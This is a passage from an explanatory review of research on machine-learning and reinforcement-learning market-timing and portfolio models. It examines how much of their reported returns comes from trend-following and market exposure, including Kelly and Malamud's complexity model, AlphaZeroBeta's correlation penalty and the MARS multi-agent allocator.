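Suppose the market loses 1% a month for six months and then gains 2% a month for the next six. The recent six months have a combined weight of 57 and the older six have 21, so the weighted average return is (57 × 2% − 21 × 1%) / 78, or 1.19%. The table compares this year with two others that have the same simple average. It shows all positions multiplied by 50 to make them easier to read, and uses v = 0.05 for calm predictors and v = 0.20 for turbulent ones.

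| Market over the past year | Simple average | Weighted average | Position, calm | Position, turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of −1%, then six of +2% | +0.5% | +1.19% | 60% | 15% |
| +0.5% every month | +0.5% | +0.50% | 25% | 6% |
| Six months of +2%, then six of −1% | +0.5% | −0.19% | −10% | −2% |

Whether dividend yields are high or low makes no difference to these positions. The predictors matter only through how much they have moved.

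The same arithmetic suggests that when the market turns, the rule takes the first loss before reducing its position but avoids most of a long decline. After a calm year of 1% monthly gains, the position is 50%, so the portfolio loses 2.5% in a sudden 5% drop. The weighted average then falls to 0.08% and the position to 4%. The rule does worse in a range-bound market. If the market repeatedly rises 3% a month for three months and then falls 3% a month for three, the rule is short at the start of every rise and long at the start of every fall. In calm conditions it loses about 1% a quarter.

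Nagel then compared the two strategies' information ratios, meaning alpha divided by the volatility of the returns that the market does not explain. The ratio was 0.26 for the complex model and 0.39 for the trend rule. To test how much of the complex model's profit the rule explains, Nagel added the rule's returns to the regression as a second factor. The complex model's alpha fell by about two-thirds, and its t-statistic dropped from 2.4 to 0.9. Adding the similarity-based version instead reduced the alpha to zero. The 12,000 features therefore contributed almost nothing beyond measuring similarity, and the trend rule accounts for most of the resulting alpha.

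This may also explain how the model behaves around recessions. It holds large positions when its predictors are steady, as they usually are outside recessions, and sells when they become volatile. It could do this without having learned anything about recessions.

### Did the regression learn the rule?

A model that follows a trend rule could still have learned the rule from the data. To check, Nagel added an artificial component to the market's returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A model that learns from returns should stop following trends in such a market, or even bet against them. The complex model kept following them, and its information ratio fell from 0.26 to −0.19. The t-statistic was −1.8, just short of significance at the 5% level. The added component has a standard deviation of about 10% a month, larger than the market's own, so the experiment is better evidence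 about the direction of the losses than about their likely size in a real sideways market.

In a second experiment, Nagel kept the real returns but scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the sign of each month's surprise in each one. This destroys most of the information about whether, say, inflation is rising or falling, but leaves the predictors slow-moving, with their calm and turbulent periods intact. The information ratio barely changed, at 0.23. Kelly and Malamud had run a similar placebo test using artificial predictors with constant volatility, and the model did not reproduce its success. Nagel argues that constant volatility removes the timing that the profit depends on. That seems right, and it means both results fit the mechanical account. As Nagel acknowledges, the scrambling can't rule out that the predictors' volatility is itself a real signal about future returns.

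Having only 12 observations also limits what the regression can learn, because 12 months of data can inform only 12 directions among its features, however many it has. Using the signal strength that Kelly and colleagues assumed in their theoretical examples, Nagel calculates that a correctly specified model with 12,000 features and 12 months of data would reach an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.017. If returns contained no noise, it would reach about 0.10. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses 600 features, on the grounds that the practical benefits of complexity run out at about 50 features per month of data. At that size, with the same signal strength, Nagel's formula gives about 0.08. The learning described in the theory is therefore a poor explanation for a measured ratio of 0.4.

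Longer training windows of 60 or 120 months did not help either, and the information ratio fell to about 0.16. This could be because old relationships go stale and make forecasts worse, though Nagel points out that complex models that choose between individual stocks had much higher Sharpe ratios with 30 years of training data than with one, as one would expect if they were learning something. Nagel disputes the claim that a complex model can discover how to time the market from a single year of returns, but accepts that large models may well beat small ones when they have enough data.

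### Averaging, intercepts and noisy predictors

Daniel Buncic's 2025 paper *Simplified* disputes the comparison between large and small models. Because the features are random, each run of the model gives a different forecast. Kelly and colleagues ran it 1,000 times, scored every run separately and averaged the scores. Buncic averaged the forecasts before scoring them, and the large models no longer had an advantage.

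The order matters because averaging forecasts before scoring them removes noise that differs between runs. Suppose each run of a small model earns 2% a year with 10% volatility, made up of 6% common to all runs and 8% specific to each (volatilities add as squares, and 36 + 64 = 100). Scored separately, every run has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2. Averaging the forecasts of many runs cancels the specific part, leaving a 2% return with 6% volatility, or a Sharpe ratio of 0.33. Large models gain little from averaging because their runs hardly differ. The small models may therefore have looked worse partly because their noise was not averaged out before scoring.

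According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is effectively one complex model. This is a fair point, since the average uses all the features in the small models. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as complexity. The choice of definition has little effect on the 12,000-feature model's own returns, so it does little to explain where those returns came from.

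Buncic's other criticism is that the original regression has no intercept, the constant that would normally represent the average return. Jonathan Berk had raised the same concern in 2023. Kelly and Malamud defend the omission by pointing out that the market's average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reply that the regression uses returns divided by their recent volatility. These scaled returns average 0.16 a month, which is far from zero, with a t-statistic of 5.

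Without an intercept, the 12,000 coefficients have to represent the average return, which they can do because most features barely change over a year and so act much like constants. Guo and colleagues prevented this by subtracting each feature's 12-month average, and the Sharpe ratio for 1931–2020 fell from 0.46 to 0.12. When they also added an intercept, the ratio recovered to 0.45, but the strategy then had a correlation of 0.97 with one that sets its position by the market's average return over the past 12 months. This benchmark is another trend rule because its window is only 12 months, although their name for it, the "historical average", may suggest a steady holding.

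They also replaced the features used for each forecast with a block from a randomly chosen period, so the predictors could contain no information about the returns being forecast. The Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real predictors when the model chose its own penalty. In 48% of months the model chose the largest penalty available, which reduces the forecast to the 12-month average.

In *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World* (2025), Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi raise a different problem, which is that measurement errors in economic predictors can limit the gains from complexity. Nagel's similarity formula suggests one way this could happen. Errors add to the measured distance between any two months, so similar months look different, and adding features doesn't recover the true values. This would matter even for a model with decades of data.

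*Is sophistication a panacea?* (October 2026) examines whether random-feature models beat the simplest forecast, zero every month. It cites a 2025 result by Shen and Xiu that, when signals are weak, a large ridge regression beats the zero forecast only if its penalty stays well above zero. Given that result, the ridgeless version that Kelly and colleagues highlighted is the hardest to defend as a forecasting method.

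### The reply and the remaining alpha

Kelly and Malamud (2025) conclude in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, a reply of about 100 pages, that the challenges "have little bearing" on the original theory or evidence. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, which is its number of features, from its effective complexity after shrinkage. They also present "ensemble complexity", which comes from combining many models, as a further virtue. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2025) repeat the Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and the t-statistic of 2.9 in a later version of the *Virtue of Complexity* slides. Kelly was still arguing for bigger models at an investment conference in 2026 (Hedge Fund Alpha, *AQR’s Bryan Kelly On The Virtue Of Complexity*).

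Guo and colleagues describe two of the reply's more specific arguments. The first is that Nagel's rule is a poor benchmark because Nagel built it after seeing the complex model's results. This matters for whether an investor in 1930 could have used the rule instead, but much less for hidden exposure, because a description of what a strategy held can be accurate even if written afterwards. The second is that a rule based only on the predictors' volatility summarises the model more accurately. That rule sets the position at 1/v and ignores past returns, so the position is always long the market and is larger in calm periods. If Kelly and Malamud are right, the complex model looks even more like ordinary market exposure.

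Guo and colleagues tested these alternatives with code that Kelly and colleagues had shared. The Sharpe ratios use returns scaled by past volatility, including those of the market itself:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Complex model, original form, z = 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Complex model, original form, ridgeless | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
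| 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Nagel's rule | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Predictor volatility only | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Over the full period, the complex model did worse than holding the market. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion in the 2022 slides that the model has nearly double the Sharpe ratio of buy-and-hold. The model's alpha can still be positive because its returns have a fairly low correlation with the market's, so it would have been of some benefit to a portfolio that already held the index.

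How much the model would have added depends heavily on the period. For the version with z = 1,000, the t-statistic on alpha is 2.8 before 1975 and 1.3 afterwards. In Nagel's chart of cumulative returns, almost all the gains had come by the 1970s. The later period includes the bear markets of 2000–2002 and 2007–2009, which should have suited a model that sells before recessions.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the return came from market exposure. If ρ is the strategy's correlation with the market, then

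Sharpe ratio = ρ × market's Sharpe ratio + √(1 − ρ²) × information ratio

and the information ratio is approximately the t-statistic on alpha divided by the square root of the number of years. For the full period this gives a ρ of about 0.3, with about a third of the return coming from market exposure. After 1975 the share is about half. The regression attributes the rest to alpha, which for a model that holds only the market means timing, whether skilled or lucky.

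Some of the model's alpha remains when Guo and colleagues control for the 12-month average as well as the market, though its full-period t-statistic falls from 3.0 to 1.8, which is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. They attribute the model's timing to its link with that average, but the original model's returns have a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the average strategy, so the average doesn't fully describe the model. Nagel's similarity formula describes it better, and controlling for that formula leaves no alpha. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the hidden exposure was to trends and calm conditions, and that the regression's design created it.

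The case provides little evidence about high beta. The model's beta at any moment equals its position, and the positions in Nagel's replication are only a few percent of capital, so average beta depends on how much an investor scales them up. If they were scaled to give an average beta of one, beta would be well above one in calm, rising markets and close to zero in turbulent ones. That would limit losses in a slow decline that begins with unsettled data, as many recessions do, but a crash after a quiet rise would come when exposure was near its highest. The strategy would probably have held a long position going into October 1987, when shares crashed without a recession.

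## One trading network trained with and without a penalty on market correlation

In *AlphaZeroBeta*, Belyakov (2026) trained one model twice on seven share indices in the US, Europe and Asia, changing only the part of its objective that discourages market exposure. This is a more direct way to study exposure than working out what an already trained model held, as Nagel and other critics had to do with Kelly and colleagues' model.

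AlphaZeroBeta is a network that takes in prices, company accounts, economic data and news sentiment for every share in an index and outputs a daily weight for each share. Belyakov trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that shifts a model in small steps towards actions that earned more reward. Each version trained on three years of data, used the next six months to decide when to stop training, and traded the six months after that. Moving these periods forward six months at a time gave 22 test windows covering 2014–2024. Belyakov repeated each window with nine random starting points (seeds), for a total of 198 runs per index.

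The trading code subtracts the average weight from every weight, which makes the portfolio dollar-neutral, meaning that its long and short positions have the same total size. The code then caps their combined size at 100% of capital. At the cap, AlphaZeroBeta is 50% long and 50% short.

### The reward

The daily reward has three terms:

reward = (r_p − r_m) / σ_p − λ₁ × Corr(r_p, r_m) − λ₂ × turnover

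The first term is the portfolio's return minus the index's, divided by the portfolio's recent volatility. The second term penalizes correlation with the index over the past 60 trading days, with λ₁ set to 0.5. The third penalizes turnover, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the portfolio weights, with λ₂ set to 0.001.

Subtracting the index's return from a portfolio's return doesn't remove the effect of market exposure, because the model can't change the index's return. Suppose the index gains 10% and two portfolios have the same volatility and no alpha. One has a beta of 0.4 and earns 4%, and the other has a beta of zero and earns nothing. After the subtraction they score −6 and −10, so the first still leads by four points. Removing the effect of beta would require subtracting beta times the index's return, an amount that depends on the portfolio.

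Dividing by volatility adds a second problem. A neutral portfolio that earns 5% with 5% volatility while the index earns 10% scores (5 − 10) / 5 = −1. If it doubles every position, it scores (10 − 10) / 10 = 0. When the index is rising, this term therefore favours larger and more volatile positions, and volatile shares often have high betas. The plain Sharpe ratio, used to train the futures allocators, does not change with position size.

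Human fund managers face a similar incentive. *Benchmarks as Limits to Arbitrage* (Baker, Bradley and Wurgler, 2011) argues that a mandate to beat a fixed index discourages managers from exploiting underpriced low-beta shares. *On the Demand for High-Beta Stocks* (Christoffersen and Simutin, 2017) found that managers of large pension assets tend to buy more high-beta shares to try to beat their benchmarks. The shift is modest; funds with more pension money held 3.8% more of their portfolio in high-beta shares, according to Huang's (2018) summary of that research.

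Dividing excess return by beta still rewards high beta in a rising market. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025) proposes a reward that includes the term (average portfolio return − average benchmark return) / β. For a portfolio with no alpha, this term equals the benchmark's return times (1 − 1/β). If the benchmark gains 10%, the term is −10% at a beta of 0.5, zero at a beta of 1 and +3.3% at a beta of 1.5.

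### A penalty that favours being short

AlphaZeroBeta relies on the correlation term to discourage market exposure. The term uses the correlation itself rather than its absolute value, so a correlation of −0.5 earns a bonus as large as the penalty for +0.5. It gives the largest bonus at −1, when the portfolio falls whenever the index rises. Belyakov avoids this in one of the simpler comparison strategies by minimising the absolute correlation, but doesn't discuss it for the network.

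The penalty term is also very large compared with the rest of the reward. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6 is only about 0.10 when measured daily (1.6 / √252), while a correlation of 0.5 subtracts 0.25 from the daily reward. Cutting the correlation from 0.5 to zero therefore raises the reward by as much as adding about 4 to the annual Sharpe ratio. Going from zero to −0.5 raises it by the same amount again, and a dollar-neutral portfolio can do this by buying low-beta shares and shorting high-beta ones.

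The trained models nonetheless had correlations close to zero, and the largest, on the S&P 500, was positive. That is a good outcome for a product sold as market-neutral, but maximising this reward should not produce it. Perhaps training stopped well short of the maximum, or the code behind the results differs from the published version. In the published code, volatility has a floor of 0.00000001, which applies on the first two days of each training episode. A 1% gap between the portfolio and the index on those days would give a reward of about a million, far larger than any later reward.

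Liu, Roberts and Zohren (2023), in *Deep Inception Networks*, had already used a penalty without this flaw. Their training loss is

−(annual Sharpe ratio) + K × |ρ|

where ρ is the correlation with a portfolio that holds every asset long. Here zero is the best value, and the units are easier to interpret, since a K of 0.5 makes a correlation of one cost half a point of annual Sharpe ratio. On 50 futures from 2005 to 2022, their networks had correlations between 0.04 and 0.16. The aim was not to sell a market-neutral product. Liu and colleagues wanted to stop the network from settling on one fixed set of weights that suited the training years, and *Multi-Factor Inception* (2023) gives the same reason for reusing the term.

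### Results with and without the penalty

Belyakov ran an ablation, setting λ₁ to zero and keeping the same network, training windows and turnover penalty. In each pair below, the first result is without the correlation penalty. The last column is the Sharpe ratio from holding the index.

| Index | Correlation with index | Sharpe ratio | Average worst drawdown | Index's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
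| Shanghai Composite | 0.42 → −0.02 | 0.95 → 1.63 | 52% → 34% | 0.30 |
| FTSE 100 | 0.51 → −0.02 | 0.65 → 0.94 | 35% → 28% | 0.23 |
| DAX | 0.48 → 0.05 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 33% → 16% | 0.51 |
| S&P 500 | 0.57 → 0.15 | 1.12 → 1.61 | 38% → 26% | 0.72 |
| Hang Seng | 0.49 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 1.04 | 41% → 21% | 0.10 |
| Nasdaq-100 | 0.61 → 0.07 | 1.10 → 1.48 | 41% → 32% | 0.90 |
| Dow Jones | 0.52 → 0.03 | 0.88 → 1.20 | 36% → 27% | 0.58 |

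The change in correlation is large and appears in all seven markets, although the three US indices share many companies, so they aren't independent tests. This is good evidence that the network picks up market exposure when trained without the penalty, as one would expect from training on past profit.

Market exposure accounted for about half or less of the unpenalised models' Sharpe ratios, from about 8% for the Hang Seng to 50% for the Nasdaq-100. For the S&P 500, multiplying the model's correlation with the index (0.57) by the index's Sharpe ratio (0.72) gives a market contribution of about 0.41, or 37% of the model's Sharpe ratio of 1.12.

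The higher Sharpe ratios are more surprising, because giving up exposure to a rising market normally lowers the best achievable ratio. The S&P 500 model's information ratio, which leaves out the market's contribution, rises from about 0.86 to 1.52. Belyakov attributes the improvement to the penalty acting as a regulariser, a restriction that stops a model from fitting accidents of its training data. Without it, the network follows the index's recent trend and loses money when the trend ends.

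That is plausible with only three years of training data. But Belyakov chose λ₁ and λ₂ by hand in pilot experiments, and settings that suit the penalised version may worsen the results of the unpenalised one. The ablation compares only two values of λ₁, so it can't show whether a weaker penalty would have done as well. A penalty isn't always necessary, since the network that traded 735 US stocks had almost no beta once it could short.

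### Equal dollars, unequal betas

How could a portfolio with equal long and short sums have a correlation of 0.57 with the S&P 500? As in any long/short fund, the two sides can have different betas. If the model puts 50% of capital into shares with an average beta of 1.5 and shorts 50% in shares with an average beta of 0.7, then

β = (0.5 × 1.5) − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.4

and a 20% fall in the index costs it 8%. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AllocFlow*, make the same point about their own dollar-neutral network for trading crypto futures, and conclude that dollar neutrality can't guarantee beta neutrality or limit drawdowns.

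A beta-neutral portfolio sizes its long and short sides in inverse proportion to their betas, a rule that *Fractal Optimization of Market Neutral Portfolio* (2016) sets out for pairs of assets. In this example, the model would hold about 32% long and 68% short, a net short position of 36% of capital, since 0.32 × 1.5 and 0.68 × 0.7 are both about 0.48.

The other common method is to keep the shares and short the index. In *Portfolio optimisation* (2024), putting half the portfolio into short S&P 500 futures reduced its beta from 1.00 to 0.114. The hedge was expensive because the index rose 48% over the test period. *Equity Factors* (2020) finds that shorting individual shares is better, before costs, if the investor can predict well enough which ones will lag the market.

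If Belyakov dropped the dollar-neutral rule along with the penalty, AlphaZeroBeta's correlation with the market could have risen because of net buying rather than the missing penalty. Belyakov calls the unpenalised version "unconstrained" and never says whether it kept the rule. However, the published code subtracts the average weight whatever the value of λ₁, and the ablation's description lists only λ₁ as changed, which suggests that the rule stayed.

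The numbers also fit a dollar-neutral portfolio. Belyakov's factor regression, discussed below, implies that the penalised S&P 500 model had a volatility of about 12% a year, compared with about 17% for the index. If the unpenalised model was similarly volatile, its correlation of 0.57 corresponds to a beta of 0.57 × 12 / 17, or 0.4. Longs and shorts with different betas are enough to produce this, as in the example above, so the rule was probably still in force.

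If so, the experiment provides little evidence about high beta. A portfolio that is at most 50% long and 50% short can have a beta above one only if the shares it buys have an average beta more than two points higher than the shares it sells. Belyakov gives no betas for the unpenalised version.

### The momentum that remains

Belyakov regressed the penalised version's daily returns on seven factors in every market except the Dow, which has too few companies to build the factors reliably. Market betas ranged from −0.004 to 0.019, and none differed significantly from zero. Daily alphas ranged from 0.029% to 0.055%, and all were significant. Momentum exposure was also significant in all six markets, with slopes from 0.09 to 0.16, and Belyakov describes the model as a moderate trend follower.

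The alphas are measured after accounting for momentum, so momentum exposure doesn't explain them. But because the portfolio is neutral to the market and still exposed to momentum, its market beta may vary more than the average suggests. *Momentum Crashes* (2011) finds that, after a major market decline, the beta of the shares that fell most rises above 3, while the beta of the shares that held up best falls below 0.5. A momentum investor owns the shares that held up and is short the ones that fell, so with 100% of capital on each side, the investor's beta would be about −2.5.

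At a momentum slope of 0.137, the figure for the S&P 500, that would give AlphaZeroBeta a beta of about −0.34, so it would lose about 3.4% if the market rebounded by 10%. The calculation uses the most extreme winners and losers, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, the exposure would come at a bad time. Daniel and Moskowitz (2016) found in *Momentum crashes* that momentum's worst losses come in volatile periods after market declines, just as the market rebounds. The 60-day correlation penalty would be slow to respond to such a change, and an average beta over 11 years would hardly show it. Market-neutral funds run by people still had shared losses in 2025 and 2026.

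### Checking the reported figures

The regression also raises doubts about the reported Sharpe ratios. On the S&P 500, alpha has a t-statistic of 3.01 over 11 years, which implies an information ratio of about 3.01 / √11, or 0.9. The exposures to the market and momentum are too small to raise that to the reported Sharpe ratio of 1.61. Across the six markets, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.8, compared with an average reported Sharpe ratio of 1.26. Part of the gap may come from averaging the scores of short windows.

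The reported spread of results is also too small. Chance alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months a standard deviation of about 1.4 (1 / √0.5). Belyakov reports a standard deviation of 0.48 across all windows and seeds for the S&P 500 model, and 0.19 for the FTSE 100 model. Spreads this narrow would make more sense for scores calculated over the full 11 years, where chance contributes about 0.3.

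Trading costs are another reason for caution. The model replaced positions worth 56% of capital a day on average. Belyakov puts the cost of trading US shares at 0.05% for the most traded tenth and 0.15% for the rest, so this trading costs between 7% and 21% of capital a year. The S&P 500 alpha of about 10.6% a year is after these costs, so the alpha before costs must have been roughly 18% to 32%. That would be exceptional for a model holding positions of at most 100% of capital in large, closely followed companies. Wang and colleagues also trained a PPO agent from scratch, on crypto futures, and the better of its long-only and long-short versions lost 36% a year. Their market and inputs were different, but PPO clearly doesn't produce such profits reliably.

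The drawdowns are the least reliable figures. Belyakov reports a worst drawdown of 67% for holding the S&P 500, but the index's largest fall in those years was about 34%, in February and March 2020. Adding daily returns instead of compounding them can't explain the 67%, although Wang and colleagues, who use this kind of accounting, warn that it can produce drawdowns above 100%. A compounded fall of 34% is a logarithmic return of −41%, and a day's ordinary return is never lower than its logarithmic return, so the daily returns can't add up to a loss of more than 41%.

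Summing gains and losses in money reproduces the figure. An investor who put 1 into the index at the start of 2014, when it stood near 1,832, had 2.62 in January 2022 and 1.95 that October. The loss of 0.67 is 67% of the original stake but only 25% of the peak. Belyakov defines cumulative return as a sum of such changes in value, although the stated formula for drawdown divides by the peak. The same calculation matches the reported 57% for the DAX and 43% for the FTSE 100. For the Nasdaq-100 it gives about 165%, not the reported 75%, so it can't be the whole explanation.

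Even a correct index figure would not be comparable with the model's 26%, because the index figure covers one continuous 11-year path, while the model's is an average over separate six-month runs, none of which can contain a longer decline. A portfolio with 12% volatility and no average gain would have an average worst fall of about 11% over six months, so 26% looks far too high for a strategy this profitable. A rival strategy that maximises the Sharpe ratio is listed with an average drawdown on the S&P 500 of 9% and a standard deviation of 31 points. These can't be ordinary drawdowns, because numbers between 0 and 100% that average 9% can't have a standard deviation above about 29 points.

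The fall from 38% to 26% may still reflect a real improvement, since Belyakov scored both versions the same way. The size of that improvement is much less certain, and these figures can't support the claim that the model's drawdowns were shallower than the index's.

Belyakov acknowledges a further problem with the Shanghai test. For the other six indices, the model could trade only companies that were in the index at the time. The historical lists for Shanghai were incomplete, so Belyakov used the membership of 1 February 2025 throughout. Companies that had left the exchange by then are missing, so a model that bought struggling firms in 2015 could choose only among those that survived. Both versions of the network used this list, so the bias may partly cancel when they are compared. But it directly affects the penalised model's Sharpe ratio of 1.63 for Shanghai, the highest of the seven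 indices. Without Shanghai, the model's average Sharpe ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.19.

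## Reinforcement-learning allocators in falling and rising markets

Averages over 11 years, like those for AlphaZeroBeta, combine results from falling and rising markets. A few studies report these results separately, which tests more directly whether learned allocators do worse when prices fall.

The main ones print no betas, but their volatilities set an upper limit:

β = correlation with the market × (portfolio's volatility / market's volatility)

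A correlation can't exceed one, so a portfolio with 20% volatility in a market with 25% volatility has a beta of at most 0.8.

### A model that led in the worse decade

The clearest counterexample comes from Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The investor sets a target, z, for average wealth at the end of the month, and the model looks for the least variable way to reach it. If x is current wealth and x(T) is wealth at the end of the month, the problem is to

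minimise Var[x(T)], subject to E[x(T)] = z

A standard rearrangement replaces the constraint with a number w, set somewhat above the target, and minimises the average of (x(T) − w)². In a simple market model, the best policy then has the form

amount in stock i = φ_i × (w − x)

The textbook method calculates φ from estimates of each stock's average return and of how the stocks move together. Average returns are hard to estimate. For a stock with 20% volatility, ten years of data give a standard error of about 6 percentage points a year (20 ÷ √10). Huang and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use these estimates. It tries random variations on the current holdings, computes the wealth each would have produced, and shifts φ towards the better ones. It raises w when final wealth is below the target and lowers w when it is above.

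The formula increases the stock holding after a loss. If the φs add up to 10 and w is 1.10, an investor with wealth of 1.00 holds 1.00 in stocks, and one with wealth of 0.95 holds 1.50. That would be dangerous in a long decline, but the tests used a one-month horizon and rebalanced once a month, so each month seems to have started afresh. Stock exposure averaged 102% of capital and never went above 124%.

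Each of the 100 experiments used ten stocks drawn at random from 300 S&P 500 companies. The table shows annual returns, volatility and worst drawdowns, averaged over the experiments.

| Strategy | Return, 2000–2010 | Volatility | Drawdown | Return, 2010–2020 | Volatility | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −2.6% | 22% | 57% | 11.1% | 15% | 20% |
| Equal weighting | 7.5% | 25% | 59% | 13.3% | 18% | 27% |
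| Minimum variance | 3.5% | 21% | 50% | 14.7% | 15% | 20% |
| Textbook version | −7.7% | 131% | 82% | −5.8% | 106% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.8% | 27% | 62% | 14.5% | 19% | 29% |

The learned model beat equal weighting by 2.3 percentage points a year in the first decade and 1.2 in the second. It had the highest Sharpe ratio in the first decade (0.37, against 0.30 for equal weighting), but four of the thirteen alternatives had higher ratios in the second. If the model's advantage came only from market exposure, it should have been larger in the second decade than in the first.

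Its exposure was about 102% in both decades, so holding less stock doesn't explain the result. Its worst drawdown was 62%, deeper than the index's, so it didn't protect investors from the crashes either. For 2000–2010, the ratio of its volatility to the index's caps its beta at 1.21, and any correlation with the index above 0.83 would put beta over one. A correlation that high is plausible for ten large US companies, so beta was probably close to one or a little higher.

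The 12-point annual lead over the index in the first decade is misleading. The pool contains only companies that stayed listed from 1990 to 2020, so none of them went bankrupt in 2001 or 2008. The stocks' returns also include dividends, while the index's return appears to leave them out, since it matches the change in the S&P 500's price level. Those dividends were worth about 2 points a year. Equal weighting is the fairer benchmark because it uses the same surviving companies, and it beat the index by 10 points.

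Some of the model's lead over equal weighting came from taking more risk. Equal weighting scaled up to the model's volatility would have returned roughly 8% in the first decade and 14% in the second, leaving the model ahead by about 2 points in the first and very little in the second.

Huang and colleagues credit the result to learning a policy directly, without estimating the market first. The textbook version did go bankrupt in 39 of the 100 experiments, with exposure as high as 63 times capital. But the learned portfolio looks a lot like equal weighting. Its largest position in any stock was 19%, its monthly turnover was almost the same as equal weighting's, and halving or doubling the learning rate changed its annual return by no more than 0.02 points. Perhaps training barely moved the weights from where they started, and the model did well mostly by avoiding large bets.

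The lead in Sharpe ratio over equal weighting is statistically significant across the 100 experiments (p = 0.0008). But all 100 cover the same dates, so together they include only two bear markets, 2000–2002 and 2007–2009.

### MARS: cautious and aggressive agents under one controller

*MARS* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a system built to adjust its behaviour to market conditions. Its ten trading agents range from very cautious to aggressive. Each takes in prices, four technical indicators, current holdings and cash, and proposes a set of trades.

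Each agent also has a network that predicts a risk score between zero and one. The score depends on how concentrated the portfolio would be, how much it would borrow and how volatile it would have been in the recent past. Training adjusts each agent to maximise

predicted reward − λ × max(0, predicted risk − θ)

where θ is the agent's risk limit and λ the size of its penalty. With λ = 2 and a predicted risk of 0.4, an agent with a limit of 0.3 pays a penalty of 0.2, and one with a limit of 0.5 pays nothing.

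A separate network, the controller, gives each agent a weight, and the system trades the weighted average of the proposals. Suppose the cautious agents propose selling 40 shares, the neutral ones propose nothing and the aggressive ones propose buying 50. With weights of 35%, 38% and 27%, the proposals almost cancel out. With weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, the system sells about 16 shares. The controller's training objective favours high, steady predicted rewards and penalises predicted risk. A risk overlay then caps each position at 20% of the portfolio, keeps some cash and forbids short selling.

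Chen and colleagues tested MARS on stocks from the Dow Jones and Hang Seng indices in 2022, when markets fell, and in 2024, when they rose. They compared it with three earlier learned systems. HRPM separates choosing a portfolio from executing the trades, DeepTrader takes market conditions as an input, and AlphaStock buys recent winners and sells losers.

| Test | Index | MARS | HRPM | DeepTrader | AlphaStock |
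|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 2022 | −3.1% | −0.9% | −3.3% | −10.7% | −36.4% |
| Hang Seng, 2022 | −19.8% | −14.5% | −19.0% | −26.7% | −24.3% |
| Dow, 2024 | +15.4% | +29.5% | +19.1% | +13.3% | +22.1% |
| Hang Seng, 2024 | +24.5% | +16.2% | +4.7% | +13.4% | −0.2% |

AlphaStock's results on the Dow fit the pattern that critics of these models describe. It beat the index by 7 percentage points in 2024, when the market rose, and trailed it by 33 in 2022, when the market fell. Its volatility in 2024 was 1.7 times the index's, so a high beta could explain all of that year's gain. But its beta in 2022 was at most 1.84, and 1.84 times the index's loss is under 6%, so most of AlphaStock's loss came from the stocks it picked. The rival systems don't show this pattern on the Hang Seng, where they fell further behind the index in the rising year than in the falling one. Chen and colleagues ran the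 rival systems themselves and may not have tuned them as carefully as their own.

MARS lost less than the index in both falling markets. Comparing it with a mix of the index and cash that has the same volatility can help show whether it chose better stocks or just took less risk. The index's share of that mix is also the highest beta MARS could have had. The figures for the mix are approximate and ignore interest on the cash.

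| Test | Highest possible beta | Return, mix | Return, MARS | Drawdown, mix | Drawdown, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 2022 | 0.98 | −3.1% | −0.9% | 19% | 16.8% |
| Hang Seng, 2022 | 0.68 | −13.4% | −14.5% | 28% | 32.7% |
| Dow, 2024 | 0.95 | +14.7% | +29.5% | 6% | 5.4% |
| Hang Seng, 2024 | 0.46 | +11.3% | +16.2% | 8% | 7.4% |

On the Hang Seng in 2022, lower risk explains the entire improvement. An investor with 68% in the index and the rest in cash would have lost slightly less than MARS, with a smaller drawdown. MARS may have lowered its volatility by holding cash or by choosing less volatile stocks, but Chen and colleagues don't report how much each contributed. On the Dow, MARS took nearly full market risk and finished about 2 percentage points ahead of the corresponding mix of index and cash. If its correlation with the index was 0.95, chance alone would produce a gap of around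 6 points in a typical year, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence of skill.

The evidence for stock selection is much better in 2024, a rising year. MARS returned almost twice as much as the Dow with slightly less volatility, and market exposure can't explain that combination. Without a factor regression, though, a lucky bet on one style or industry would look the same as stock selection.

On average, the controller did not shift towards caution when the market fell. The cautious, neutral and aggressive groups had weights of roughly 35%, 39% and 27% in both years. The weights fluctuated more in 2022, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a defensive reaction. When they replaced the controller with equal weights, the return on the Dow fell from 29.5% to 17.1%, but they ran this test only for 2024, so there is no comparable evidence that the controller helped in the bear market.

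The 2022 figures have other weaknesses. The Dow fell 8.8% in the calendar year, but the results table lists a loss of 3.1%. The annualised returns imply a test of about 11 months, which seems to have begun in late January, after the Dow had already dropped more than 5%. Chen and colleagues also say they used 50 members of each index, although the Dow has only 30. They ran the system with a single random seed, and changing the number of agents from ten to five cut the 2024 return on the Dow from 29.5% to 12.0%, so luck in training may matter a good deal.

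### The 2022 fall with no cash allowed

A portfolio that must stay fully invested can't cut its losses by holding cash. Fernandes and Desell (2026), in *Financially Guided Deep Portfolio Optimization*, tested six networks under this constraint on 50 large US stocks from January 2022 to November 2023. They trained the networks directly, rather than by reinforcement learning, on a loss function that rewards gains relative to losses, penalises very bad days and spreads risk across the stocks. Every 60 trading days, they retrained the networks on all the data so far and updated the portfolio weights.

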